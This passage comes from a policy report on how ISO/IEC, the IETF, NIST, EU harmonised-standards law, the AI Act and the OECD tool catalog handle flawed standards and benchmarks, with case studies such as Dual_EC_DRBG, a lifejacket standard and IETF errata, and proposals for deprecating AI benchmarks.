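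The institute's study of its own transcripts is therefore better evidence of candour, because nobody outside the institute could have found the miscounted refusals it reported. METR also disclosed more than it had to when it published Barry's note, which drew attention to uncertainties larger than the mistake METR had just fixed. In both cases, readers depended on the evaluator to look for and report its own errors.

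## How do standards organisations correct a standard that is wrong?

METR could replace its time horizons as soon as it had a fix. An ISO or IEC committee can't change a standard that quickly, because its member national standards bodies must agree again before the technical content can change. However, outsiders can look up who may start a change, who decides and how long most steps may take.

### Four routes at ISO and IEC

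The two organisations rewrote these rules in 2026. ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its members a single set of procedures for both, which took effect on 5 October. New rules for reviewing published standards apply from May 2027.

| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification, which explains the text without changing it | National bodies, other committees, certifiers and a few others | A group of the committee's experts | Four weeks once the group accepts the request |
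| Correction | Anyone who tells the committee's secretariat | The chief executive's office, once the committee's chair and secretary confirm the error | No deadline |
| Amendment or revision | The committee | National bodies, by vote | 36 months to reach the final approval stage |
| Withdrawal | The committee | The committee | At least six weeks if it votes by correspondence |

Of these routes, only a correction changes the text without a vote. Before issuing one, the chief executive's office weighs the cost to the organisation against the interests of users. The procedure does not require anyone to tell users that the secretariat is investigating a suspected error, so they may keep applying a faulty passage in the meantime.

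A working group of experts drafts the amendment or revision. The committee normally comments on the draft for at least eight weeks, though its chair can skip this stage. All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise, a second six-week vote usually follows.

Under ISO/IEC rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. If only participating members vote, the second condition is harder to meet. A vote of 22 to 8, for example, meets the first condition but fails the second, because 8 is more than a quarter of 30. A little over a quarter of the voters can therefore keep a faulty passage in force by voting against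 the draft that corrects it.

ISO and IEC now automatically cancel any project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. The limit should speed up most work, but cancelling a project that was meant to fix a fault leaves the fault in place.

A committee must also review standards that nobody has complained about. Each document has a stability date, until which the committee expects it to stay unchanged. Before that date, the committee must decide whether to confirm, amend, revise or withdraw the document. For a first edition, the date can be at most five years away. Each confirmation can extend the date by up to 12 years, and the committee can confirm a document any number of times. It can still start a revision earlier whenever it thinks one is necessary.

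National bodies can appeal against a decision within eight weeks. A participating member can also appeal against inaction, for instance if a committee ignores a fault that threatens safety. Scale AI had no such remedy when OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Pro. But a company or researcher who finds a fault in an ISO standard has no right of appeal either, and must persuade a national body to act. (EU governments can separately object to standards that EU law relies on.)

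### How one word can change a requirement

A small correction can change what companies have to do. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and auditors certify companies against it. In the 2013 edition, safeguard A.8.1.1 required companies to identify the assets "associated with information", but only recommended keeping an inventory of them. ISO marks this difference with verbs, using "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation.

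In September 2014, about a year after the standard appeared, ISO/IEC (2014) published a corrigendum that made two changes to the sentence. It replaced "should" with "shall", which made the inventory compulsory, and it added information itself to what companies must list. An auditor could then object if a company listed its servers and laptops but left out its customer records, an omission that the original wording allowed.

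The corrigendum gives the old and new wording but no reason for the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had always meant to require an inventory or had changed its mind. If it had changed its mind, this was not a correction and should have been an amendment, which goes to a vote. The new sentence begins, "Information, other assets associated with information and information processing facilities", and readers have to work out whether the facilities are a separate item on the list.

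A second corrigendum, from ISO/IEC (2015), followed late the next year. Both corrigenda are two pages long and free, although the standard itself costs money. National editions can take much longer to be corrected. Slovakia's standards office issued the 2014 corrigendum as a correction to its own edition in January 2019, more than four years after the original. The 2013 edition was replaced less than four years later, in October 2022.

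ISO and IEC must now publish each corrigendum together with a corrected version of the standard that lists the changes in its foreword. New buyers will get the right text in a single document, but people who own the old version still need to hear about the correction.

### Anyone can report an error in an internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the technical rules for exchanging data online and publishes them in a series of documents called RFCs. An RFC never changes after publication, so a separate public list records its errors, as the RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs* explains.

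Anyone can add to this list by submitting the original text, a corrected text and the reasons through a web form. The report appears online immediately, marked as "reported". If the error is technical, the system emails the people responsible for the document, usually including its authors and the area directors. These directors sit on the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which oversees the IETF's technical work. A director, or someone a director chooses, then marks the report as verified, rejected or "held for document update". The last label means the RFC does not need a correction now, but whoever writes a future version should consider the point.

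*Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports* (Russo and Mahoney, 2025) traces the RFC errata list back to 2000, when its purpose was to stop readers from repeatedly reporting the same typing mistakes. At first, reviewers could only verify or reject a report. Neither label suited the many reports that correctly identified a mistake too minor to mislead anyone. Verifying them would have mixed trivial corrections with serious ones, and rejecting them would have implied that the text was correct. In July 2008, the IESG therefore reserved "verified" for errors that could cause practical problems or significant confusion, and created a third label for harmless ones (IESG, 2008).

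The current rules (IESG, 2021) sort reports differently. Reports of typing and grammar mistakes now count as verified, and the RFC Editor's staff handle the obvious ones so that the area directors don't have to. A report of a technical error counts as verified only if the solution is clear and fits the original intent. If the solution is unclear, the report is held.

This almost reversed the meaning of "held": before 2021 a held report was usually about something trivial, but now it may describe a real technical fault that nobody yet knows how to fix. The new rules do not apply to reports that reviewers had already processed, so both kinds have the same label and readers need the date to tell them apart.

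The 2021 rules are also stricter about changes to how a protocol works. Reviewers should now generally reject small changes of this kind, which the 2008 rules let them hold in unclear cases. Correcting a fault in a protocol's design requires a new RFC, which takes far longer. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues cite a median of 1,170 days from first draft to publication for standards in 2020.

### A real fault with a bad fix

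Each report combines two claims, that the text is wrong and that the proposed text is right. Soon after the IESG announced its 2021 rules, an IETF participant who signed as Bob pointed out in the mailing-list thread *Updated IESG Statement* that a report can identify a real error but propose a bad fix, which might make the problem worse. None of the three labels lets a reviewer accept that the text is wrong but reject the fix, and programmers may assume that a verified fix is safe to use.

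Reviewers can work around this by editing the proposed text before verifying it, or by holding the report until someone finds a better solution. But the site still displays the bad fix while the report is held, and readers cannot tell from the label that the fix is the part in doubt. A newly submitted report is riskier still, because the site shows its proposed fix before anyone has checked it. Separate labels for the problem and the fix would solve this. They would also suit benchmarks, where an auditor can prove an answer key wrong without knowing the right answer.

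Unchecked reports can stay on the list for years. *Errare humanum est* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2023) has the best count and analyses all 6,759 reports from 2001 to 2022.

| Status | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Verified | 42.5% |
| Held for document update | 30.3% |
| Rejected | 13% |
| Reported but not yet processed | 14.2% |

About 960 reports remain unprocessed, some of them more than a decade old. In November 2008, the RFC Editor's *Report on RFC Errata* (2008) counted 1,551 reports, more than half of them unverified. The unprocessed share has fallen sharply since then, but the number of unprocessed reports has not. In a mailing-list thread from December 2024, Moonesamy found 979 pending reports by counting the records that named no verifier. That method may overstate the backlog, because many early records never listed the verifier's name.

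Even a simple correction can take a long time to verify. In August 2021, a reader reported that "Practices" should be "Practice" in RFC 2026, which describes how the IETF makes standards. Lars Eggert, the IETF's chair at the time, verified the report almost two years later, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*.

A held report may also never lead to a correction. McQuistin and colleagues found 930 RFCs with at least one held report, and later RFCs had updated or replaced only 40% of them. The share of held problems actually fixed could be lower still, since an update need not fix every problem reported.

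The IETF community has discussed replacing the errata system but has not agreed on a new one. Stephen Farrell's proposal, *Something Better Than Errata* (2024), expired in June 2025 without adoption. The drafts by Russo and Mahoney describe the existing process as a starting point for reform but do not change it, and the March 2026 version had no formal standing.

Warning readers about a known error takes less work under the IETF's procedure than under ISO's. The drawback is that the IETF's public list mixes good corrections, bad corrections and misunderstandings until someone sorts them. For software already in use, an unconfirmed warning is probably worth having despite this drawback, provided that readers can see its status.

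### A generator with a possible back door

ISO corrections and IETF errata are not meant for faults that a committee included deliberately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to deal with such a fault in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had supplied the method.

Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys. A random number generator calculates a long series of bits from an unpredictable seed. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate its later output and may be able to work out the keys.

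Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. If the internal state is the number s, the generator calculates the point sQ and outputs most of its x-coordinate. The x-coordinate of sP then becomes the next state. Working out s from sQ is meant to be infeasible. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a secret number d for which P = dQ. After reconstructing sQ from the output, that person can calculate

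d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state. The generator withholds only 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so there are at most 65,536 possibilities to try.

According to the archived article *Dual EC DRBG*, the first published doubts about the generator came from Kristian Gjøsteen, who studied a draft of NIST's standard and showed on 16 March 2006 that the output was slightly predictable. Thirteen days later, a paper by Daniel Brown anticipated the back door. NIST published the standard, SP 800-90, that year and included the generator. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the possible back door at a major cryptography conference. Bruce Schneier also warned about the generator in 2007 and noted that it was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013).

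NIST kept the generator for another six years. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the back door. NIST responded that month by advising people to stop using the generator, turning the published standard back into a draft, and inviting comments until 6 November. About 70 government vendors were still using the generator at the time, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014).

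On 21 April 2014, NIST issued a draft without the generator and asked for comments by 23 May. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* dates the final version to 24 June 2015. The formal removal thus came 21 months after the warning and more than nine years after Gjøsteen's paper. ISO and ANSI, another American standards body, had also standardised the generator, and NIST could not withdraw it on their behalf.

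NIST took the most urgent step first by warning users, which gave them a reason to switch at once while the slower revision of the text went on. It cited its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm", without waiting for proof that the NSA knew the secret number. That was a sensible standard of proof, because the same document already included safer generators and users lost little by switching.

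### What NIST changed afterwards

NIST knew about the problems with Dual EC DRBG but misjudged them. Kelsey (2015) acknowledged in a talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, that people had identified both the bias and the possible back door while NIST was still developing the standard. The changes that followed solved neither problem. For example, users could generate their own P and Q in a way that ruled out a back door, but apparently nobody ever did.

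John Kelsey, who worked on cryptography at NIST, gave four reasons for the failure. NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves. The small group of editors ignored or played down outside criticism. One of those editors championed the generator and wanted existing products to comply with the standard. And NIST's records were so poor that its staff later struggled to reconstruct what had happened.

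An outside panel of experts reviewed the case in 2014, and NIST's advisory committee then recommended that NIST hire more technical staff and be able to reject the NSA's advice. According to Kelsey, NIST planned to name every co-author of a standard, including those from the NSA, and to require public analysis of any algorithm the NSA had developed. It also planned to publish and answer every formal comment, and to keep an email address open for each document so that people could report faults between comment periods.

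Answering every comment in public is the change that best addresses this failure. If NIST had done this in 2006, it would have had to explain why it was keeping a generator with a known bias. But an organisation that cannot judge a criticism will not correct the error, even if it records every comment. Kelsey thought that such procedural changes were mostly not enough by themselves, and put more weight on independent expertise and a different culture.

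### What would an empty record say about an AI standard?

AI standards are much younger than the standards described so far. In 2022, ISO and IEC published TS 4213, a Technical Specification for measuring how well machine-learning classifiers perform. ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, followed in December 2023. NIST's main guidance on AI, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, dates from January 2023.

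If one of these documents has no published correction, it may be free of serious errors, too new for anyone to have found them, or not read closely enough. The IETF's record covers thousands of documents, and only 32.7% of the standards-track RFCs that McQuistin and colleagues examined had any error reports. An empty record is therefore normal even where anyone can report errors for free.

A standard's age affects how many of its errors have been reported. Half of the technical error reports on RFCs came more than 1,138 days (just over three years) after publication, an age ISO/IEC 42001 will not reach until early 2027. The usual delay may be longer, because this figure leaves out errors that nobody has reported yet.

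But a standard's youth does not fully explain a lack of corrections. ISO/IEC 27001, which like 42001 sets requirements for management systems and lets companies seek certification, needed a correction within about a year, probably in part because so many people used it. An auditor deciding whether a company passes must settle what each sentence requires, and will notice a "should" where a "shall" belongs. Fewer readers have a reason to read voluntary guidance, such as NIST's framework, that closely.

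The number of error reports an RFC receives also seems to depend heavily on how closely it is scrutinised. Internet Standards, the most mature RFCs, average 2.17 reports each, while experimental RFCs average 0.39. More people read Internet Standards and write software from them, and many have been around for longer, so the gap probably doesn't mean that they contain five times as many mistakes. RFCs that other documents cite more often also tend to have more reports, though the correlation is modest (0.33).

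A short list of corrections is therefore weak evidence of an AI standard's quality. It would be stronger evidence if many organisations had applied the standard independently and could easily report problems. Price is an obstacle to checking. Anyone can read an RFC for free, but a researcher who wants to compare the formulas in TS 4213 with a textbook must first buy the document or find a library that has it.

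Working through one invented example could quickly expose an error in a formula. Suppose a standard misprints the formula for precision, the share of a classifier's positive results that are correct, by dividing by the number of real cases instead of the number of positive results. If a classifier finds 80 of 120 real cases and raises 20 false alarms, its precision is 80 out of 100, or 80%, but the misprinted formula gives 80 out of 120, or 67%. ISO could issue a correction because the error would lead people to apply the standard incorrectly.

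A poor choice of measure would be harder to correct. Suppose the same standard required companies to report only overall accuracy, even for rare diseases, where a classifier can score well by declaring everyone healthy. There could be no wrong formula to fix, so the committee would need an amendment or a revision. The faults that matter most in AI evaluation, such as weak validity, are usually of this kind and need the same slower process.

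### Three years for a standard, 18 months for a benchmark

That route is long compared with the life of an AI benchmark. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, half the time ISO and IEC allow for a revision to reach its final approval stage. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, about the time allowed for the three standard comment and voting periods plus publication.

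ISO and IEC can publish an International Standard faster, about 18 weeks after voting starts, if the committee skips the comment stage and the draft needs no technical changes after the vote. A Technical Specification such as TS 4213 needs only an eight-week vote. But experts must write the draft first, and even 18 weeks is most of the roughly five months during which OpenAI recommended Pro.

How much slow correction matters depends on what the standard contains. The definition of precision will still hold in ten years, and companies benefit if it stays the same. A requirement to use SWE-bench Verified would have gone out of date before most committees could have removed it. A standard for AI evaluation should therefore define measures, reporting rules and ways of checking a test, and leave the names of particular benchmarks to a separate list that is quicker to update.

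Existing ISO/IEC rules let a committee whose document will need frequent changes ask for a maintenance agency, which has delegated power to update the document, or publish the standard as a database. The committee could use either one to keep a list of acceptable benchmarks and mark those that no longer work. If it wants a maintenance agency, it must ask early enough for the management board to decide before the standard is published.

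## What happens when the law relies on a flawed standard or test?

A company that dislikes a correction to a voluntary standard can usually keep using the old version. It has less freedom once a law accepts the standard as evidence that a product is legal. By then, companies have designed products around the standard and paid for certificates based on it, so a correction can leave them unable to show that their products are legal.

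A benchmark with legal force would cause the same difficulty. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the questions. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly, and never gives the wrong answer listed in the key, scores 56% and goes on sale without the safeguards. When the test's makers correct the key, the model's score rises to 70%. The developer followed the rules, but its model now lacks safeguards the law requires. The developer will want time to add them, while the people exposed to the risk need them at once.

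### How a European standard gains and loses legal force

The EU has faced this problem for decades because its product laws set general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, dates this approach to 1985 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

Under EU Regulation 1025/2012, the European Commission asks one or more of three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to draft a standard by a deadline. The organisation has a month to accept or refuse. Once the draft is finished, the organisation and the Commission assess whether it meets the request. If the standard also satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference in the EU's Official Journal without delay. Authorities must then presume that a product following the standard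 complies with the parts of the law the standard covers, which lawyers call the presumption of conformity.

The European Commission cannot edit a standard it has requested, because only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide to adopt, revise or withdraw it. In a letter about AI standards, the Commission wrote that it can only review them once they exist and decide whether to endorse them (European Commission, 2025). It can therefore cancel a faulty standard's legal effect on its own, but it needs the standards organisation to correct the fault.

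Article 11 of the regulation lets a member state or the European Parliament object if it considers that a standard "does not entirely satisfy" the legal requirements. Companies and researchers cannot object themselves and must persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. The objector sends a detailed explanation, and the Commission notifies interested parties, who since July 2016 have had four weeks to comment. The Commission then consults a committee or outside experts and makes one of three decisions.

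| Decision | Effect on a company that follows the standard |
|---|---|
| Publish the reference, or maintain it | The presumption covers everything the standard covers |
| Publish or maintain it with a restriction | The company must show compliance another way where the restriction applies |
| Refuse to publish it, or withdraw it | The company can still use the standard but gets no presumption |

Losing the presumption doesn't make a product illegal, but the company must find other evidence that it meets the law. The Commission also informs the standards organisation of its decision and can request a revision.

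A government can object to a standard before its reference appears in the Official Journal, and it has good reason to do so then, because it is easier to refuse a standard legal effect than to withdraw that effect later. Before publication, the committee of member states only advises the Commission. After publication, a stricter procedure applies, in which a large enough majority of member states can block the Commission's draft decision.

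### A lifejacket that did not inflate

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1217* (2019) describes how Sweden objected to three lifejacket standards in September 2014, after an employee fell into cold water and an automatic lifejacket failed to inflate. Swedish investigators found that the gas cylinder had worked loose during use, as had cylinders in several other lifejackets. The standards contained no requirement that would have kept the cylinder in place.

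The CEN committee responsible for the standards denied that they were at fault and blamed a defective design, which it said a proper risk assessment would have caught. Sweden replied that the design followed the standards. The Commission sided with Sweden because products made to those standards had still caused accidents. On 17 July 2019, it restricted the references to the standards, so that twelve clauses in each no longer gave a presumption that a lifejacket met the safety requirements in dispute. The other clauses kept their effect, much as the sound items in a benchmark stay in use when only the flawed ones are deprecated.

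The decision took four years and ten months and came too late to have much effect. The standards gave a presumption only under an old directive, and that presumption had already ended on 20 April 2019. Lifejackets that had reached the market under the directive before then could stay on sale. The correction also contained an error. Its annex gives the first of the three standards the number of the third, although the first standard's title shows which one the Commission meant.

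A dispute about a test method moved faster. In July 2014, France objected to a standard for measuring how much radio energy the body absorbs from a phone. The reading depends on the gap between the phone and the body, and France wanted the test distance to reflect how people carry their phones. This was a validity fault, since a laboratory could follow the method perfectly and still test the phone at an unrealistic distance.

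The Commission accepted the objection about 21 months later, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/537* (2016), using the objection procedure in the radio equipment law of the time. It kept the standard's legal effect but added a warning to apply until the standard was revised. Under the warning, laboratories should leave no gap between the device and the body when they test exposure of the limbs, and "not more than a few millimetres" for the trunk. Users therefore had guidance without having to wait for the standards organisation, but two laboratories could still choose different distances and get different readings.

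After these decisions, later editions of both the phone and the lifejacket standards drew new objections in autumn 2020, according to the European Commission's *Notification system*, a web page that lists objections. A European Commission decision (2023) records that CENELEC had by then amended the phone standard. A standard for the sand and gravel in concrete drew objections in 2015 and again in 2025, both times against a text last amended in 2008.

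The list contains 43 notices from June 2013 to December 2025, none of them about AI. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the regulation judged the procedure slow, complex and inefficient, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025). Many of the objections concern products that can visibly hurt people, such as toys and lawnmowers, and Sweden had an accident to investigate. A flawed AI test could pass a dangerous model without leaving comparable evidence, so governments would depend more on people who audit the tests.

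### Standards under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same mechanism. Article 40 gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to general-purpose models if they conform to a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal.

Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a fallback if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that fall short of the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It can do so only if no reference to a suitable standard has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely to appear within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a standard.

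The Commission can correct a common specification more easily than a standard because it owns the text and can amend it itself if a member state points out a fault. But it would then be judging criticism of its own work, as METR does with its time horizons, and fewer outside experts might have helped draft the specification. In *Common Specifications*, the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium calls for the Commission to use such specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for openness.

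The AI standards have taken a long time. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and it proposed changes to the request in January 2025. Work was still under way in late November 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained that the Commission was not doing enough to keep the process open and accountable. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. It still asked the Commission for more openness, according to its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later.

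Other fields also face this delay. A European Parliament briefing, EPRS (2026), notes that the Commission's evaluation highlighted the slow pace of standard-setting. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that it expects to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would also let companies use interim results to support a claim of conformity. That would help companies that now have no standard to follow, but it would also give legal weight to texts that fewer people have checked, which would make quick corrections more important.

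### Where the AI Act relies on benchmarks

Benchmarks have a looser role in the Act than standards do. Eriksson and colleagues note that Article 51 and an annex make benchmarks part of the evidence for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, a classification that brings extra duties. A faulty benchmark would not always change the result, because the Act as adopted also presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Benchmarks matter most for models below that line, and for developers above it who argue that their model is less capable than its size suggests.

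Once a model is in this class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Because the Act names no particular test, nobody has to amend it when a benchmark stops being state of the art. But the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for announcing when that happens. A developer could go on reporting a discredited benchmark in good faith, or choose it because the score looks good.

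Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, though this gives them no presumption of conformity. Early drafts of the code mentioned benchmarks as a way to assess risk. Article 56 requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate the code's review as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge. That clause sets no timetable, and discovering a faulty test does not automatically trigger a review, so the clause suits gradual updates better than urgent corrections.

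### An official list of benchmarks to avoid

San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the AI Office fill this gap with a public list of deprecated benchmarks. The list would focus on tests of safety-critical abilities, such as helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. The office would regularly review commonly used benchmarks by looking at developers' reported scores, weighing published criticism, testing models itself or consulting experts. It could accredit other organisations to cover less urgent risks and specialised fields.

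Each entry would come with a report and a right of appeal, as in the paper's general framework. The office would send notices to national AI authorities and affected AI programmes on a regular schedule, or immediately if it found a critical flaw. Researchers and legal investigators could still get permission to use a listed test.

The legal basis for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper cites Article 15(2) as a mandate to manage evaluations, but that provision only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 51(3) is more useful because it lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks used to classify models. However, a power to add tests may not include a power to ban them. An advisory list would raise fewer legal doubts.

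The paper also suggests that authorities could block access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks. Taken literally, this would penalise a developer that ran three good tests and also reported a score from a deprecated one. Developers would learn to publish fewer results. Disregarding the score and asking for better evidence would be enough.

It is unclear whether the AI Office would know enough to judge a benchmark. The Commission already relies on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer organisation ANEC wants the Commission to replace them with a permanent in-house team of specialists. NIST's trouble with Dual_EC_DRBG shows the risk of a public body depending on others for expertise.

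But the Commission already has some of the expertise it needs. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 110 studies of benchmark flaws, work at its research centre. Deprecating a test also takes less knowledge than repairing it. To reject SWE-bench Pro, a regulator could check a sample of the roughly 200 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers called broken, rather than write better tests for all 731. The greater danger is that a small office would mostly react to audits that companies choose to publish, and companies have more reason to audit the benchmarks on which they trail. The office would need enough staff to audit some benchmarks of its own choosing.

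The list might also lag behind the field. If a decision took 21 months, as the phone decision did, the AI Office would have condemned SWE-bench Verified after developers had moved on from it. Formal notice periods and appeals protect benchmark makers but add to the delay, and benchmark makers can reasonably demand more of this protection when the legal consequences are stronger. The AI Office could publish a warning as soon as it has credible evidence and attach legal consequences only after any appeal. NIST similarly advised people to stop using the suspect generator long before it finished revising the standard.

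A late entry does little harm by itself, since without the list there would be no official warning at all. But it does harm if developers treat a benchmark's absence from the list as approval. To prevent this, the office could also list the benchmarks it has reviewed and found acceptable, with review dates, so anyone could see which ones it had never examined.

The AI Act does not require such a list, and The Brussels Times' summary of the October 2026 reform mentions none. The closest existing power is in Article 13 of Regulation 1025/2012, which lets the Commission officially identify outside bodies' technical specifications as suitable for public purchasing of computer and communications technology. If a specification changes or no longer meets the criteria, the Commission can withdraw that status after consulting experts. EU law can therefore accommodate a revocable endorsement of outside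 technical work, but this power applies to purchasing, not AI evaluations.

### Who can read the standard?

Fewer people check a standard for faults when they have to buy it. This matters more when the standard has legal effect, because people who never chose to use it, such as patients or job applicants, may depend on it.

Public.Resource.Org, a US non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the reasons for keeping them behind a paywall. But the ruling concerned a request for particular documents and did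 not order anyone to put all harmonised standards online.

More than two years later, the rules were still unsettled. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to harmonised standards and uncertainty about their legal status among the problems behind the reform the Commission proposed in October. The proposal would write the court's rulings into the regulation and provide free access to the standards through dedicated repositories. The Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to it. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with two other business groups on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's aims but asks for a stronger voice for small firms.

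Free access to a standard should make its errors easier to find, though the internet standards show that it doesn't guarantee people will report them. It also threatens validity less than opening up a benchmark would. Publishing all of FrontierMath's problems could have let models learn the answers, but a definition of accuracy or a rule for reporting results works just as well after everyone has read it. Restricting access to such standards therefore protects the publisher's income rather than the quality of the test.

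The proposed repositories would hold standards developed under EU law, but errors are best found before a standard is added to one. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from Europe's trade union confederation, explains that confidentiality rules cover all ongoing AI standards projects, and refers readers to their national standards body for details. If outsiders can read a standard freely only once its reference is in the Official Journal, they will start looking for faults when companies are beginning to rely on it and the stricter procedure for removing its legal effect already applies.

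## What do catalogs of evaluation tools do about flawed entries?

The publisher of a catalog of AI tools can't edit the tools, because other people wrote them, but it can describe a tool's limits, lower its rating or remove it from the list. If it does none of these, a reader may take the listing as a recommendation. Similarly, the European Commission can't edit the text of a faulty standard but can withdraw its legal effect.

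### Who checks an entry?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched one of the largest of these catalogs in 2023 to help people apply its principles for trustworthy AI. The catalog lists software, guidelines, training courses and metrics, which are formulas for measuring qualities such as fairness.

The OECD says anyone can submit a tool to its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, whether or not they made it. The OECD also automatically imports the GitHub projects that the most people have bookmarked or copied, though it gives the cut-off as the top 1% in one paragraph and the top 10% in another. ChatGPT fills in labels such as a tool's purpose and intended users, and the OECD then reviews them. Partner organisations also contribute; the AI Standards Hub, for example, adds published AI standards from its own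 database.

The OECD gives conflicting accounts of whether it vets the entries in its catalog. On its submission form, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, it promises to vet each tool before publication, and elsewhere it says its staff do so "to ensure accuracy and objectivity". But in a disclaimer at the foot of the catalog's pages, it says the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". In its disclosures, it also says that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of what other people submit.

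These statements may mean that staff check whether a submission is in order and belongs in the catalog, but not whether the tool works. That would be a reasonable limit, though readers would need to know about it. Even the check on what belongs seems light, since in June 2026 the OECD added an entry for a system that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings.

Each entry in the OECD's catalog has a link for proposing changes, and the OECD regularly reviews the catalog and encourages organisations to update their entries. It removes entries that nobody has updated for two years. Because this rule depends on updates rather than accuracy, a flawed method can stay indefinitely if its team keeps updating the entry, while a sound formula that needs no changes could be removed. The entries show no changelog of the kind Inspect Evals requires, so readers can't tell what has changed or why.

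### An audit of 18 governance tools

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), from the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, is the main audit of such guidance. It surveyed more than 30 tools and related projects from governments and international organisations, leaving out tools that companies publish. Eighteen met the study's definition of an AI governance tool, roughly a means of mapping, measuring or managing an AI system's risks that puts principles of trustworthy AI into practice. They ranged from questionnaires, such as Canada's impact assessment, to software, such as Singapore's AI Verify. The study counted the OECD catalog as one tool.

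Kaye and Dixon reviewed academic criticism published between 2017 and 2023 and interviewed experts, but they didn't test the tools. They singled out three methods that researchers had found unsuitable for measuring AI systems. One was the four-fifths rule, a US test for discrimination in hiring. The other two, SHAP and LIME, are techniques for explaining a model's decisions. Seven of the 18 tools (38.9%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three. Kaye and Dixon found 15 such entries in the OECD catalog.

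Only one of the 18 tools named the four-fifths rule, but others pointed to fairness software that relies on it. The US Government Accountability Office, for instance, mentioned the AI Fairness 360 toolkit as an example of guidance. One of the toolkit's algorithms draws on a 2015 paper that generalises the rule's 80% threshold. To discover this link, an official would have had to trace the method through the toolkit's documentation.

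VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools "include 'faulty fixes'", but a tool counted even if it mentioned one of the study's three methods only in passing. Chile's standard tender documents, for example, only mention LIME as a possible explanation method. The Monetary Authority of Singapore counted too, although it had cautioned in one document that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias". AI Verify, by contrast, runs SHAP. The share of tools that use one of the three methods is therefore probably below 38%. The share with any flawed method could be higher than 38%, because the study didn't look for others.

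The 15 OECD entries need similar care. Two of them, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, estimate how much each training example is worth to a model. They share some mathematics with SHAP but don't explain individual predictions, so criticism of SHAP's explanations doesn't automatically apply to them. The study also gives two different counts of OECD entries for the criticised methods, "at least 12" in its summary of findings and 15 in its appendix. The lower number seems to cover only SHAP and LIME, and the other three entries rely on the four-fifths rule.

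### The four-fifths rule outside hiring

The four-fifths rule comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. An employer calculates the share of applicants it selects from each race, sex or ethnic group. If one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts the group at a disadvantage.

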